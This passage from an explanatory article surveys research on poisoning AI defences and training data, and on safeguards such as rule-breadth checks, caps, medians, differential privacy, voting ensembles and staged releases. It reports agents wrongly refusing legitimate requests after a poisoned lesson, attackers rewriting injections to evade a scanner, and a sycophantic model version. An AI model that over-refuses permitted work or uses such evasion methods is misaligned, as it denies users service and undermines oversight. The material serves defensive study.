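Noor and Jiang ran the experiment ten times with an agent built on Nvidia's Nemotron, each time giving it five legitimate requests to add or invite people. With ordinary SED rules, the agent completed all 50. After one poisoned episode, it completed 18 and wrongly refused at least one request in every run. The ordinary SED had also learned from an injection, but of a different kind, so having rules does not by itself explain the drop.

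The agent still completed every unrelated task, and SED still blocked the injection, which succeeded in none of 60 attempts but in all six when the agent had no rules. A developer who measured only protection against attacks would conclude that SED was working perfectly.

Further poisoned episodes did not make the rule broader. SED never deleted it, but its effect weakened as the agent did more harmless work. The success rate on the legitimate requests recovered to about 60 to 65 per cent, though requests to add several people at once remained a problem.

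Le and colleagues had found no loss on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, but the two studies are hard to compare, partly because they used different agents. According to Noor and Jiang, SED's published AgentDojo test also used the benchmark's answer key to decide which episodes to learn from. No such key exists in real use, so Noor and Jiang used SED's judge instead.

### Where the attack fails

The attack works only if the agent falls for the injection. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 followed none of eight injections in the chat setting and none of eight in a banking setting. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash followed none of 16 in the banking setting, but Noor and Jiang give no comparable count for chat. When the agent resists, SED has no harmful episode to learn from. This limits SED's benefits as well as the attack, so the agents that gain most from SED are also the easiest to poison through it.

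A second susceptible model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, showed a weaker and less consistent effect. SED sometimes wrote an over-broad rule from its failures and sometimes a suitably narrow one.

Noor and Jiang also tried five ways to corrupt SED directly, and all of them failed. They tried to get the attacker's instructions copied into a rule, but SED described the attack without including them. They added other memories to crowd out a useful rule, but SED still found it because it retrieves rules by relevance. An attempt to make SED merge several rules into an unsafe one left the protection intact or strengthened it. Forged records of harmful actions failed in all ten cases because the judge checked what the agent had actually done. The judge also recognised all three attacks that split the harm into innocent-looking steps.

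These were small tests with fixed methods, so a more persistent attacker might do better. Still, the forged records failed, which means that an attacker cannot poison SED just by describing an attack and has to carry one out. Noor and Jiang tested only one defence and mainly one type of task, and they used the same model throughout to judge episodes and write rules.

SED also learned wrong rules when nobody was attacking it. Its judge sometimes marked legitimate but sensitive work as harmful, such as adding a colleague from the same company or summarising a restricted channel for someone with permission to read it. SED could then write a rule against such work. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens, but Le and colleagues' example of the investigator shows the same fault. An operator who finds an over-broad rule therefore cannot assume an attacker caused it.

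Attackers can still benefit from over-refusal. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) notes that attackers who fail to get harmful answers past a guard can instead try to make it block harmless requests, which denies service to legitimate users. A defence that learns from legitimate traffic tends to fail by letting attacks through. *WAPP* (2026) tested a web firewall that learns which inputs to accept, and found that 0.5 per cent poison was enough to break its protection, although it still blocked no legitimate inputs.

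### Teaching a defence what to allow

SED keeps only its failures, so its rules are based on much more evidence about what to block than about what to permit. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard whose memory entries each pair the conditions for blocking a type of attack with a description of similar requests to allow. For example, the guard might block a fictional story used to request working details of a weapon but allow a discussion of safety procedures that uses the same vocabulary.

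Removing this contrast from the entries raised false refusals on AgentHarm from 6.3 to 20.5 per cent. It also reduced successful attacks from 25.9 to 19.4 per cent, so including the contrast lets more attacks succeed.

Membrane still became stricter as it learned. The researchers exposed it to 12 streams of requests, each containing a type of attack it had not trained on. Its overall score clearly improved on 11 of the streams, but false refusals also increased on 11 of the 12. On the hardest stream, a series of persuasion attacks against an agent, the attacks' success rate fell from 73.9 to 34.5 per cent while false refusals rose from 5.1 to 17.0 per cent. The tests also supplied a harmless counterpart for every harmful request, which a live system would have to find or write for itself.

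Noor and Jiang borrowed the idea to repair SED. They gave it the harmful episode along with a matched legitimate request, such as a user asking to add somebody to a channel. SED could then distinguish the two by who had made the request.

Their second repair checks the breadth of each new rule before SED saves it. A language model writes eight legitimate requests that the rule might affect, such as inviting one colleague or adding several people at once. The check rejects a rule that would block them, or that forbids an action regardless of who asked for it. SED then tries up to twice to narrow the rule so that it passes the check and still catches the original attack. If neither attempt succeeds, SED keeps the narrowest version that catches the attack. The table shows how many legitimate requests the agents completed.

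| Version of SED | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 52% | 44% |
| With a matched legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| With the breadth check | 88% | 60% |

The 52 per cent is higher than the 18 out of 50 in the main experiment because it comes from a separate batch of runs, which shows how much the results vary. The injection never succeeded under either repair. Both repairs helped, but the evidence does not show which is better, because their margins of error overlap on Nemotron and their order is reversed on gpt-oss-120b. That model's percentages also don't fit the two tasks and ten repetitions that Noor and Jiang describe, so it is unclear how many requests they represent.

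With the breadth check, nobody has to choose an example by hand, and the check also covers more kinds of request. On Nemotron, the agent added several people at once in eight of ten runs with the check, but in only three of ten with the single example. *FORK* (2026) describes a learning guard that takes its examples from harmless tasks the agent has completed and uses them as evidence against over-broad rules.

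Of the 25 rules checked, 15 were already narrow enough, SED narrowed nine, and one stayed too broad. In some wrongful refusals, the rule correctly allowed the user's request, but the agent refused it because it looked so much like the attack. Checking only the rule will miss this, so developers also need to test how the agent behaves when given the rule.

### Poisoning a memory with two sides

Choi and colleagues tested whether Membrane's paired entries could withstand poisoning. One attacker controlled the feedback the guard learned from, and a stronger one could write entries directly into its memory. Both tried to make the guard refuse harmless requests. Before any poisoning, the guard refused 10.8 per cent of them.

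| Attacker | False refusals, 10% poison | False refusals, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the feedback | 10.8% | 15.4% |
| Writes entries directly | 22.1% | 32.1% |
| Writes directly, but unvetted entries have a tenth of the weight | 10.0% | 10.8% |

The attackers had much less success in getting harmful requests through. Attack success started at 2.1 per cent and never rose above 2.5 per cent. At the higher rate of poisoning through feedback, false refusals rose from 5.0 to 9.2 per cent, even though the poison was meant to make the guard more permissive. Choi and colleagues explain that the guard uses entries as background information when it judges a request, so a false entry cannot directly make it accept one.

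This agrees with Noor and Jiang's finding that poisoning more easily makes a defence too strict than too weak. Rapid Poison is the exception, perhaps because it changed a classifier's weights, where a false association can directly affect the decision.

Reducing the weight of unvetted entries worked because the guard then never retrieved the poisoned ones. But genuine lessons from new attacks are also unvetted at first, and Choi and colleagues did not measure how much protection the guard loses while those lessons await approval. They also left out an attacker who knows the guard's instructions and writes false descriptions of what it should allow. SED is less exposed to such an attacker because its rules mostly describe what to block.

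### Shared libraries of attacks

A defence would learn faster if it could also use attacks on other people's systems. In *CAITLYN*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a defence that can share its lessons through a central library, though most of their tests cover what a single copy learns on its own.

CAITLYN scans the material an agent reads. When it misses an attack, a language model writes a new detection rule, and a program checks that the rule catches the known examples and flags no more than one of five harmless samples. The harmless samples are a weak test for over-broad rules, because a rule that wrongly blocked a fifth of legitimate material would pass about 74 per cent of the time. CAITLYN therefore applies a second filter for over-broad rules before using a new rule.

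Given 200 attacks of new kinds, CAITLYN wrote 24 rules that passed the first check. The second filter kept only four of them, though it presumably prevented many false alarms. Those four rules halved the attacks' success rate on three different agents, from about 78 to 39 per cent. Nearly all the gain came from three of the nine types of attack, and four other types still succeeded most of the time.

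Liang and colleagues then let an attacker read the four rules and rewrite attacks that CAITLYN had blocked, with five attempts at each. The attacker got 38 of 113 past the scanner. After learning from these 38, CAITLYN caught them all, but its false alarm rate on harmless material rose from 0.4 to 2.0 per cent. The increase is small in absolute terms, but the researchers ran only one such round, and an attacker who wanted to cause false alarms could keep supplying new variants.

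With a shared library, one participant's bad lesson could reach everyone, much as the crafted files on VirusTotal led several antivirus companies to write signatures for them. Liang and colleagues recognise that an attacker could pose as an ordinary participant and submit invented attacks or harmful rules. They leave sharing off by default, and a submitted rule takes effect only after it passes local tests, an independent automated review and an inspection by a human expert.

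They argue that these steps would stop poisoning, but they did not test them, and they describe an attack on the whole review process as an open research question. Human inspection also slows down the sharing that was supposed to speed up learning. Reviewers may also have little evidence for judging a rule. The rule that stopped Noor and Jiang's agent from inviting colleagues came from a genuine attack and blocked it, so an expert who checked only those two things would approve the rule.

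## Limiting what each source can teach

A reviewer who cannot tell from a rule's content whether it is too broad can still check who supplied the evidence for it. Several safeguards use that information to limit how much any one source can change what the system learns, even if nobody recognises the source's data as poisoned.

### Recording where a lesson came from

Provenance records let a developer limit what each source can change. The shop could let customers' complaints change how its assistant words an apology, but let only staff findings change when the assistant pays refunds. Each lesson should keep the trust level of its least trusted source. If an employee copies a customer's story into a report without checking it, the report still counts as a customer's story.

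As long as the labels are correct and the software enforces them, someone with only a customer account cannot change the refund rules, however many complaints they write. The guarantee fails if an attacker takes over a staff account or a label goes missing. If an agent rewrites a complaint as its own note, the label is lost unless the software carries it over. A trusted partner may also pass on data from strangers, as VirusTotal did to antivirus companies. CAITLYN, the defence built by Liang and colleagues, records the lineage of each new rule, so staff can at least find out where it came from.

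The drawback is that customers are usually the first to encounter a failure, and the shop learns nothing about refunds from them until staff take up the case. A less strict version gives untrusted records less weight, as Choi and colleagues did with unvetted memories, but it also slows learning from honest sources.

### Caps and false accounts

A cap limits how many records one account can contribute to an update. Suppose 10,000 customers each send the shop one honest rating, and a gang sends 100 false ones from a single account. Hillel and colleagues found that a mixture like this was enough to teach a model false financial news, at least in a multiple-choice test. A cap of five ratings per account cuts the gang's contribution to five. To get back to 100, the gang needs 20 accounts, or 100 if the cap is one.

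The protection therefore depends on what an account costs. If each account needs a £2 phone number, the gang pays £40 under the first cap and £200 under the second. If only customers who have bought a £25 kettle can send ratings, 100 accounts cost £2,500, less what the gang makes reselling the kettles. The guarantees for bandit algorithms depend on the total corruption, which caps also limit, but only as long as false accounts are expensive.

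Growth in honest traffic may not make poisoning harder. If the attack needs 1 per cent of all ratings, the gang must open ten times as many accounts when the shop has ten times as many customers. If it needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, the same 20 accounts are enough. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves an intermediate result for one method of adjusting a trained model to users' preferences. The number of preferences an attacker must control in each round grows with the square root of the number of users. With 100 times as many users, the attacker needs ten times as many false preferences, so the share they must control falls to a tenth of what it was.

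Caps also limit honest customers who have a lot to report. Under a cap of five reports per customer, a hotel that finds the same fault in thirty of its forty kettles can report only five of them.

### Averages that ignore extremes

Even under a cap, a single extreme value can distort an ordinary average. Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point, the share of false values needed to move an estimate as far as an attacker likes. A trimmed mean instead discards a fixed share of the values at each end before averaging, and the median takes the middle value.

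Suppose seven customers suggest fair compensation for a faulty kettle: £20, £22, £24, £25, £26, £28 and £30. A gang then adds three claims of £1,000.

| Method | Honest claims only | With three false claims | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | £25 | £317.50 | 0% |
| Mean after trimming 20% at each end | £25 | £188.83 | 20% |
| Mean after trimming 30% at each end | £25 | £27.25 | 30% |
| Median | £25 | £27 | 50% |

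Below its breakdown point, an estimate can still move, but only by a limited amount. The gang shifts the median by £2 here, but if it supplied half the claims, it could shift the median as far as it wanted. A scale with fixed ends limits how far even the ordinary mean can move. On a five-star scale, a gang that supplies a tenth of the ratings can move the average by at most 0.4 stars.

The median treats an honest extreme claim the same way as a false one. If the three large claims came from customers the kettle had scalded, the shop would still arrive at £27.

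### Raters who exaggerate

People who rate a model's answers may also exaggerate to get the model they want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one rater disagrees with all the others and claims a strong preference about a feature that nobody really cares about. In the worst case, this rater can make an existing training method produce a model that is almost worthless to the group.

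A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with ten raters achieves at most a tenth of the total satisfaction that the best model would give them. The proof uses a voting theorem, under which such a method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options.

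They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, and picks the model that does best under pessimistic assumptions about the remaining uncertainty. A rater's potential gain from lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each rater makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The guarantee assumes that the model can vary each feature independently. It also requires many varied comparisons from every rater, which a customer who leaves one rating does not provide.

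Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, remove the reward for exaggeration by counting only the direction of each preference. Each person has one vote on every choice between two answers, however strongly they feel, so the answer that does less good can win. If six customers prefer short replies by 1 point each, and four prefer full explanations by 5 points each, the vote favours short replies even though full explanations would do more good, by 20 points to 6. The result covers people who misreport their own preferences, but a gang with 20 false accounts would still have 20 votes.

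Developers can also try to assess the raters. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and giving more weight to ratings from users who tend to prefer the stronger one. An attacker could pass this test by rating honestly on every subject except the one they are targeting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that reward truthful opinions even when nobody can check the answer, but a small payment is unlikely to deter someone who expects to profit from a poisoned model.

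Removing suspicious raters can greatly change what a model learns. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that excluding the most inconsistent raters from two sets of ratings reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This result does not show which verdicts were right. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers differ greatly in how they choose and combine raters, and often explain their choices only partly or not at all.

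### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits each training item's influence during the update. Researchers developed it to stop a model from revealing any one person's data. It usually works by adding random noise to training or to the finished model. In its basic form, changing one training item can multiply or divide the probability of any outcome by at most e^*ε*. A smaller *ε* means a tighter limit.

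Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used this to limit poisoning. Let *J* be the attacker's expected cost, such as the distance between the trained model and the one the attacker wants. If the attacker changes *k* items, then

*J*(poisoned data) ≥ e^(−*kε*) × *J*(clean data)

At *ε* = 0.1, the attacker must change at least 7 items to halve the cost and at least 24 to cut it to a tenth. At *ε* = 1, one item may be enough to halve it and three to cut it to a tenth. The guarantee holds against any attack, including unknown ones, but it weakens quickly as more items are poisoned.

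Experiments by Ma and colleagues are consistent with this. Changing 10 of 317 data points had little effect on a classifier with *ε* = 0.1. In a test on 1,598 wines with *ε* = 1, changing the data for 100 of them moved the predicted quality of a poor wine well towards the attacker's target. The attacks had less effect than the formula allows, so the real protection may be stronger than the guarantee, or better attacks may exist.

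The exponent in the formula grows in proportion to the number of items, so it is 100 times larger for a gang that sends 100 complaints than for a customer who sends one. Differential privacy therefore also needs a cap on what each account can contribute. Differential privacy limits honest sources as strictly as attackers. At *ε* = 0.1, one true report can raise the chance that the model learns any particular behaviour by at most about 10.5 per cent of its previous value.

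### Models that vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a way to guarantee individual answers against data poisoning. The method divides the training data into separate shares, trains one model on each, and takes a vote among the models. A fixed calculation on each item determines its share, so adding one item cannot move any other to a different share.

Suppose 100 models vote 60 to 40. Each poisoned item that an attacker adds reaches only one model and at worst flips its vote, which narrows the gap by two. After nine such items the vote is still at least 51 to 49, but a tenth could produce a tie. Altering an existing item can affect two models, because the altered version may move to another model's share of the data, so the result is safe against only four alterations.

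The guarantee does not depend on what the poison looks like. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not work on a model trained without poison.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model sees only a small part of the data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for image classifiers. The last column shows how many added or deleted items the system could withstand and still guarantee correct answers for half the test images.

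| Task | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Photographs in ten categories | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs in ten categories | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |

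On the easy task, more models gave more protection for a small loss of accuracy. On the harder tasks, adding models made each one so inaccurate that their votes scattered, which reduced the protection too. The results were much better when the attacker could change only labels, because every model could then train on all the images and only the labels had to be divided among the models. With 1,000 models, accuracy on the photographs was 89 per cent and the system withstood 392 false labels. A shop could benefit from this only if attackers could change the ratings but not the complaints.

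*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that other methods cannot do much better. It conjectures that a learner that needs at least *n* examples to get an answer right can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones in a training set of *N*. Suppose one complaint in 1,000 concerns a certain lamp, and the assistant needs five such complaints to learn the right response. It needs about 5,000 complaints in all, so a shop with 50,000 could tolerate roughly ten poisoned ones. If the conjecture holds, the rarer the subject, the fewer false reports any defence can withstand.

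### How far the guarantees reach on language models

Voting is harder for a language model because it writes one token at a time and every token affects the next. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) offers one guarantee that the poison cannot change the answer at all, and another that it cannot produce a particular harmful answer.

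In their largest test, the researchers divided 50,000 examples of tool use among 500 versions of a model with 1 billion parameters. For the median request, an attacker would have to make at least 249 changes to the data to change the system's choice of tool call. The system picked the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning. But running the 500 versions one after another on a single processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them all at once would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

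The guarantees were weaker for training on human preferences, which is closer to learning from customers' ratings. Ghitu and Wicker split these data among 20 versions of models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Against nine changes to the data, the best method could guarantee the first token of the answer for 42 to 62 per cent of prompts, and only about one token per answer on average. The vote gave more protection in practice than it could guarantee. When they poisoned a tenth of the preferences, the attack succeeded up to 49 per cent of the time against single models but at most 6 per cent of the time against the vote.

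These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. If the original model already contains a backdoor, all 20 versions may inherit it and vote the same way. The models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A company that updates its model every few hours would also have to retrain every affected version each time.

### Screening the content

Screening is meant to remove poisoned data before training, whereas voting allows some in and relies on outnumbering it. Wang and colleagues found that strict filters in online learning also discard honest data. A filter that judges each example separately may also miss poisoned examples, since they can look harmless individually.

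*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for collections of images with text that looks for patterns an attacker cannot easily avoid. A small amount of poison works only if many examples push the model in the same direction, so the poisoned examples tend to share patterns even when each looks harmless. The filter checks how often phrases recur and whether similar images also have similar texts, then removes examples that rank as suspicious on several measures.

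Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4 per cent of the poison and 5.4 per cent of the clean data. The best competing filter removed 46.9 per cent of the poison and 23.0 per cent of the clean data. But removing most of the poison did not always stop an attack. In one case, the filter removed 91 per cent of it and the attack still succeeded 94 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the filter worked. For two of the three attacks they adapted, changing the images to evade the filter also made the attack much weaker. The third, a backdoor triggered by text, evaded the filter without becoming much weaker. Using two alternative wordings cut the share of poison caught from 100 to 13 per cent, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6 to 16.5 per cent.

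The filter also missed all the poison from one attack at each of four rates below 5 per cent, while discarding 10 per cent of the data. It had caught the same attack in the main test, where the poison rate, inferred from the removal figures, was only about 0.3 per cent, so a low rate alone does not explain the failure. On data with no poison, it removed 5 to 10 per cent of the examples in single-source collections and 20 per cent of those in a mixed one. It discarded 41 per cent of the examples from one source in the mixture and 6 per cent from another, so a shop using such a filter might lose far more data from some groups of customers than from others.

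### When the unusual report is true

These methods resist poisoning because they discount reports that come from only a few sources, but a true report of a new failure may come from only one source. Suppose one kettle in 2,000 has a handle that comes loose when the water boils, and a customer reports the fault to a shop that has never seen it. A median ignores the report, and differential privacy limits its effect. In a vote among 100 models, each trained on a separate share of the data, the report reaches only one model, which the other 99 can outvote. To teach a majority of the models about the fault, the shop would need true reports in at least 51 shares.

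TraceGuard looks for shared patterns, so it has a different weakness. It might let the single report through, but it could flag a sudden wave of honest complaints about loose handles as a coordinated attack because their words and photographs are similar.

One option is to wait for independent confirmation. If the shop sells 400 kettles a day, it sells a faulty one every five days on average. If half the affected customers complain, it gets a report every ten days, so waiting for three reports takes about 30 days, during which the shop sells about six faulty kettles. A gang with three accounts could file three reports in an afternoon. Requiring confirmation therefore delays honest customers more than attackers, unless the confirmation comes from something the attacker does not control, such as the courier's records or the returned kettle.

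The shop could instead act on a single report from someone it trusts, such as an employee or a customer whose earlier claims it has checked. This is faster, but few people qualify. If trusted reporters buy 1 per cent of the kettles, one of them will get a faulty kettle about every 500 days. A patient gang could also earn that trust by filing honest claims for a year.

Reproducing a reported failure in-house is the strongest safeguard where possible, because the evidence then no longer depends on the person who reported it. Staff can often test a reported jailbreak by running the prompt on the model, so one report from a stranger may be enough. Newsome and colleagues propose the same approach for worms, running the software that a worm attacks. Rare physical faults are harder to reproduce. If the shop tests ten kettles from its warehouse, it has about a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a loose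 handle. It would need to test about 6,000 for a 95 per cent chance, so it does better to ask for the customer's own kettle back.

Reproducing an event proves that it happened, but the system may still learn the wrong lesson from it. In Noor and Jiang's experiment, the injection was real, yet the defence learned to refuse harmless requests. The shop would therefore also need to check how broadly any new rule applies.

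The shop can therefore investigate an unusual report before letting it influence training, so that one witness can start an inquiry but can't change the assistant alone. But an attacker can waste staff time by inventing faults. If each inquiry takes half an hour, 100 false reports use up 50 hours. Requiring customers to return the kettle first would make sending many false reports expensive, but the shop would then never investigate a true report from a customer who had thrown the kettle away.

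## Testing, delaying and reversing updates

Suppose the shop has investigated a complaint and trained a new version of its assistant on it. The shop can still test the new version before release, delay it, or reverse the update later. These safeguards can stop poisoning that got past the limits on sources and the screening of content.

### Measuring the harm an item does

One defence that Nelson and colleagues tried on SpamBayes was Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which judges a training item by its effect instead of its appearance. To check a new message, they drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from mail they already had. They trained the spam filter once on the 20 messages and once on those 20 plus the new one, then compared its mistakes on the 50 test messages. They repeated this with five different draws and averaged the results. If the new message caused too many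 extra mistakes, they left it out of the training data.

The researchers tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven versions of the attack that stuffs messages with common words. On average, each attack message made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more of the legitimate test messages, while each ordinary spam message caused at most 4.4 more errors. Any threshold between the two figures would catch every attack message and accept all the ordinary spam. But the gap is not wide, and an attacker with a shorter word list might get under the threshold. The researchers did not test this possibility.

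The tiny training set makes the method sensitive. One message among 21 can visibly change the filter, whereas its effect among 10,000 would be too small to measure. However, testing 10,000 messages this way takes 100,000 training runs, which is feasible for a simple spam filter but not for a large language model.

RONI can only detect harm that shows up in the test data. Suppose training on a complaint makes the shop's assistant pay any claim that contains a certain odd phrase. None of the trusted claims contains the phrase, so the assistant decides them all the same way whether or not it was trained on the complaint. RONI missed the targeted attacks on SpamBayes for a similar reason.

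Poison spread thinly over many items also gets through. If the shop rejects any complaint that changes more than one test decision in 100, a gang can send 50 complaints that each change a fifth of a decision and together could change ten. Testing complaints in groups would reveal this, but the shop would have to reject or investigate whole groups, including the honest complaints. Even a group test would miss the German lists that Clarke and colleagues created.

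The test data must also be up to date. If a new courier has started breaking kettles, training on honest complaints may make the assistant do worse on last year's claims, which date from a time when most kettles arrived intact. RONI would then discard the complaints the assistant most needs to learn from.

### Comparing a new version with an old one

Testing the whole updated model catches harm that no single item causes. Before each release of Composer, Cursor runs a set of tests that includes its own benchmark, CursorBench. The shop could keep 1,000 past claims that staff settled by inspecting the kettles as a fixed test, and never train on them. Because the claims stay the same, a change in the score must come from the assistant.

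The version an update is compared with matters as much as the test. Suppose the shop compares each update with the previous version and rejects it if the assistant's error rate rises by more than 0.5 percentage points. If an attacker raises the error rate by 0.4 points with each update, every update passes, but after 20 of them the error rate has risen by 8 points. At Cursor's pace of one version every five hours, 20 updates would take a little over four days.

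Comparing each update with a frozen reference, an old version that the shop keeps and never updates, shows the total change. If the shop also allows a rise of at most 2 points over the version it launched with, and each update adds 0.4 points, the sixth update fails because the total has reached 2.4. The accumulated change is also easier to detect. On 1,000 claims, a shift of 0.4 points is only four decisions, which could be chance, but a shift of 8 points is 80 decisions.

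The shop can divide the reference test in two to allow for what the assistant has legitimately learned since launch. One part, with a strict limit, covers answers that should never change, such as refusing to send one customer's refund to another customer's account. The other, with a looser limit, covers answers that depend on current prices, couriers and products. Staff will have to revise these answers from time to time.

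The shop can also run the frozen version alongside the new one on live claims, letting only the new one act. If they disagree on 60 claims out of 2,000, staff can examine those 60. The comparison covers situations that nobody put in the test and shows exactly which decisions the learning has changed. It won't reveal a backdoor until somebody uses the trigger, but staff then have a good chance of noticing the first use.

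In a staged release, a small group of customers gets the new version first while the rest keep the old one. A shop might start with 1 per cent of customers, move to 10 per cent and then release the update to everyone. Because customers on both versions are shopping in the same week, a seasonal rise in complaints affects both groups equally and does not look like a fault in the update.

Small stages limit the damage, but the shop also learns less from them. If it handles 2,000 conversations a day, a 1 per cent stage covers only 20 of them. A fault that affects one conversation in 500 would then appear about once every 25 days, compared with about once every two and a half days at 10 per cent. An attacker with a backdoor can wait for the full release before using the trigger. A staged release also fails if it measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI found when the users in its A/B test liked the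 sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

### What waiting catches and what it costs

All these checks take time. Suppose the shop's reviewers have a 20 per cent chance each day of recognising a poisoned lesson that is waiting for release. After *n* days they have caught a share

1 − 0.8^*n*

of the poison. A seven-day wait catches 79 per cent. But if the lesson is genuine, the flaw it would have repaired also stays open for seven days.

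The benefit of each extra day shrinks. The first day catches 20 per cent of the poison and the seventh only another 5 per cent, while a day with an open flaw costs about the same each time. The best wait therefore depends on three things: the share *s* of lessons that are poisoned, the damage *H* that a poisoned lesson does if the shop adopts it, and the daily cost *c* of leaving a real flaw open. The expected cost per lesson is

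*s* × *H* × 0.8^*n* + (1 − *s*) × *c* × *n*

The table uses invented figures, with one lesson in ten poisoned and £5,000 of damage from each poisoned lesson that gets through.

| Daily cost of a real flaw | Best wait | Poison caught |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | 11 days | 91% |
| £50 | 4 days | 59% |
| £200 | None | 0% |

The calculation assumes that reviewers have the same chance of catching each poisoned lesson every day. In practice, some are easier to recognise than others. Suppose half the poisoned lessons each have a 40 per cent chance of being caught each day, and the other half have no chance. Reviewers still catch 20 per cent on the first day, but only 49 per cent by the end of a week, and waiting longer gains almost nothing. Delay helps only if evidence keeps arriving, such as the courier's records or a returned kettle.

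### Learning at two speeds

With a single waiting period, the shop has to choose between leaving flaws unfixed and learning from poisoned data. It can avoid much of this conflict by first putting a narrow, temporary block on the behaviour that seems to have failed, and later deciding whether to change the assistant permanently.

Suppose customers report that the assistant accepts staged photographs of one model of kettle. The shop can immediately impose a two-week rule that claimants must return the kettle. If the report is false, the rule inconveniences some honest customers before it expires, at a cost of perhaps £100. Waiting a day to impose it would save only 0.1 × £100 × 0.2 = £2 on average, far less than the £50 a day that a real flaw would cost.

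The block also makes it cheaper to wait before changing the assistant itself. If it cuts the cost of a real flaw from £50 a day to £5, the same formula raises the best wait for the permanent change from 4 days to 14, by which time the reviewers have caught 96 per cent of the poison. The expected cost per lesson, including the cost of false blocks, falls from about £385 to about £95. These savings depend on the invented figures, but the reason for them is general. Fast measures can be safe if they are small and expire, and they give slower measures time to work.

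The shop should use that time to try to reproduce the failure in a sandbox, where mistakes are recoverable, as Jin and Lee advise. Staff submit staged photographs to a copy of the assistant and see whether it pays. If it does, they train the copy on the new lesson, check that it now refuses those claims but still pays honest ones, and run the reference tests. They add the lesson to the live assistant only after the copy passes these checks. If they cannot reproduce the failure, the block lapses and they leave the assistant unchanged.

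Attackers can also exploit the fast response. A gang that files a new false report every two weeks could keep the block in place indefinitely, which would be an availability attack. The shop can prevent this by renewing a block only if staff have reproduced the failure. But the block could then lapse when a real flaw is rare or otherwise hard to reproduce, so somebody will have to decide those cases individually.

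Blocking also cannot repair a wrongful refusal, such as when the assistant turns away a customer with a cracked kettle. The equivalent quick measure is to send similar claims to staff. This takes staff time, and the assistant can learn nothing from the claims until staff have reviewed them.

### Guarantees based on when poison arrived

The time at which data was collected can also support a formal guarantee. A guarantee that covers only a limited number of poisoned items offers little protection if an attacker can easily produce more, but an attacker cannot add items to data that has already been collected. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, therefore measure an attack by its *earliness*, which is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its *duration*, which is the time between its first and last poisoned items. A defence can then tolerate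 any number of poisoned items, provided the attack began recently enough or was short enough.

Temporal aggregation defends against data poisoning by training a new model each month on recent data only and having the latest models vote. Suppose 24 models, each trained on a single month of data, vote 20 to 4 for the correct answer. An attack that began seven months ago can have reached only the latest seven models. Even if it flips all seven from the correct answer to the wrong one, the correct answer still wins 13 to 11. With an eighth month, the attacker could force a tie.

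Training each model on more months weakens the protection against short attacks, because one poisoned month then reaches several models. If each of the 24 models used twelve months of data, one poisoned month could affect twelve of them.

Wang and Feizi tested the method by sorting 191,939 headlines from the news site HuffPost into 41 categories. They simulated monthly updates from 2012 to 2017 and tested the models on the later half. With 24 models, each trained on one month of data, the guarantee covered a sizable share of headlines against attacks that had started up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that had lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The vote was only slightly less accurate than a single model trained on the latest month, which got 54 per cent of headlines right. It needed hardly any extra training, since operators who retrain every month already produce the models and only have to keep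 them.

The average hides large differences between subjects. When the researchers trained a single model on the latest twelve months of data instead of the latest month, accuracy on world news fell from 59 to 26 per cent because the older news was out of date. Accuracy on travel rose from 52 to 62 per cent because older examples were still useful. A shop might likewise keep examples about refund rules for longer than examples about couriers.

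The guarantee assumes that attackers cannot set the dates on their data. That is reasonable if the shop stamps each complaint on arrival, but less so if it imports dated records from a partner. The guarantee also fails against attackers who send a little poisoned data every month for years, as does a comparison with the previous version.

The vote delays accurate new information for as long as it delays poisoned data. If customers start reporting loose handles this month and all the older models give the old answer, 13 monthly models must learn the new answer before it wins the vote. With daily models, this would take 13 days, but a 13-day attack would then be enough to win it too. A system that uses this method therefore still needs a faster way to respond to new failures.

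### Undoing a poisoned update

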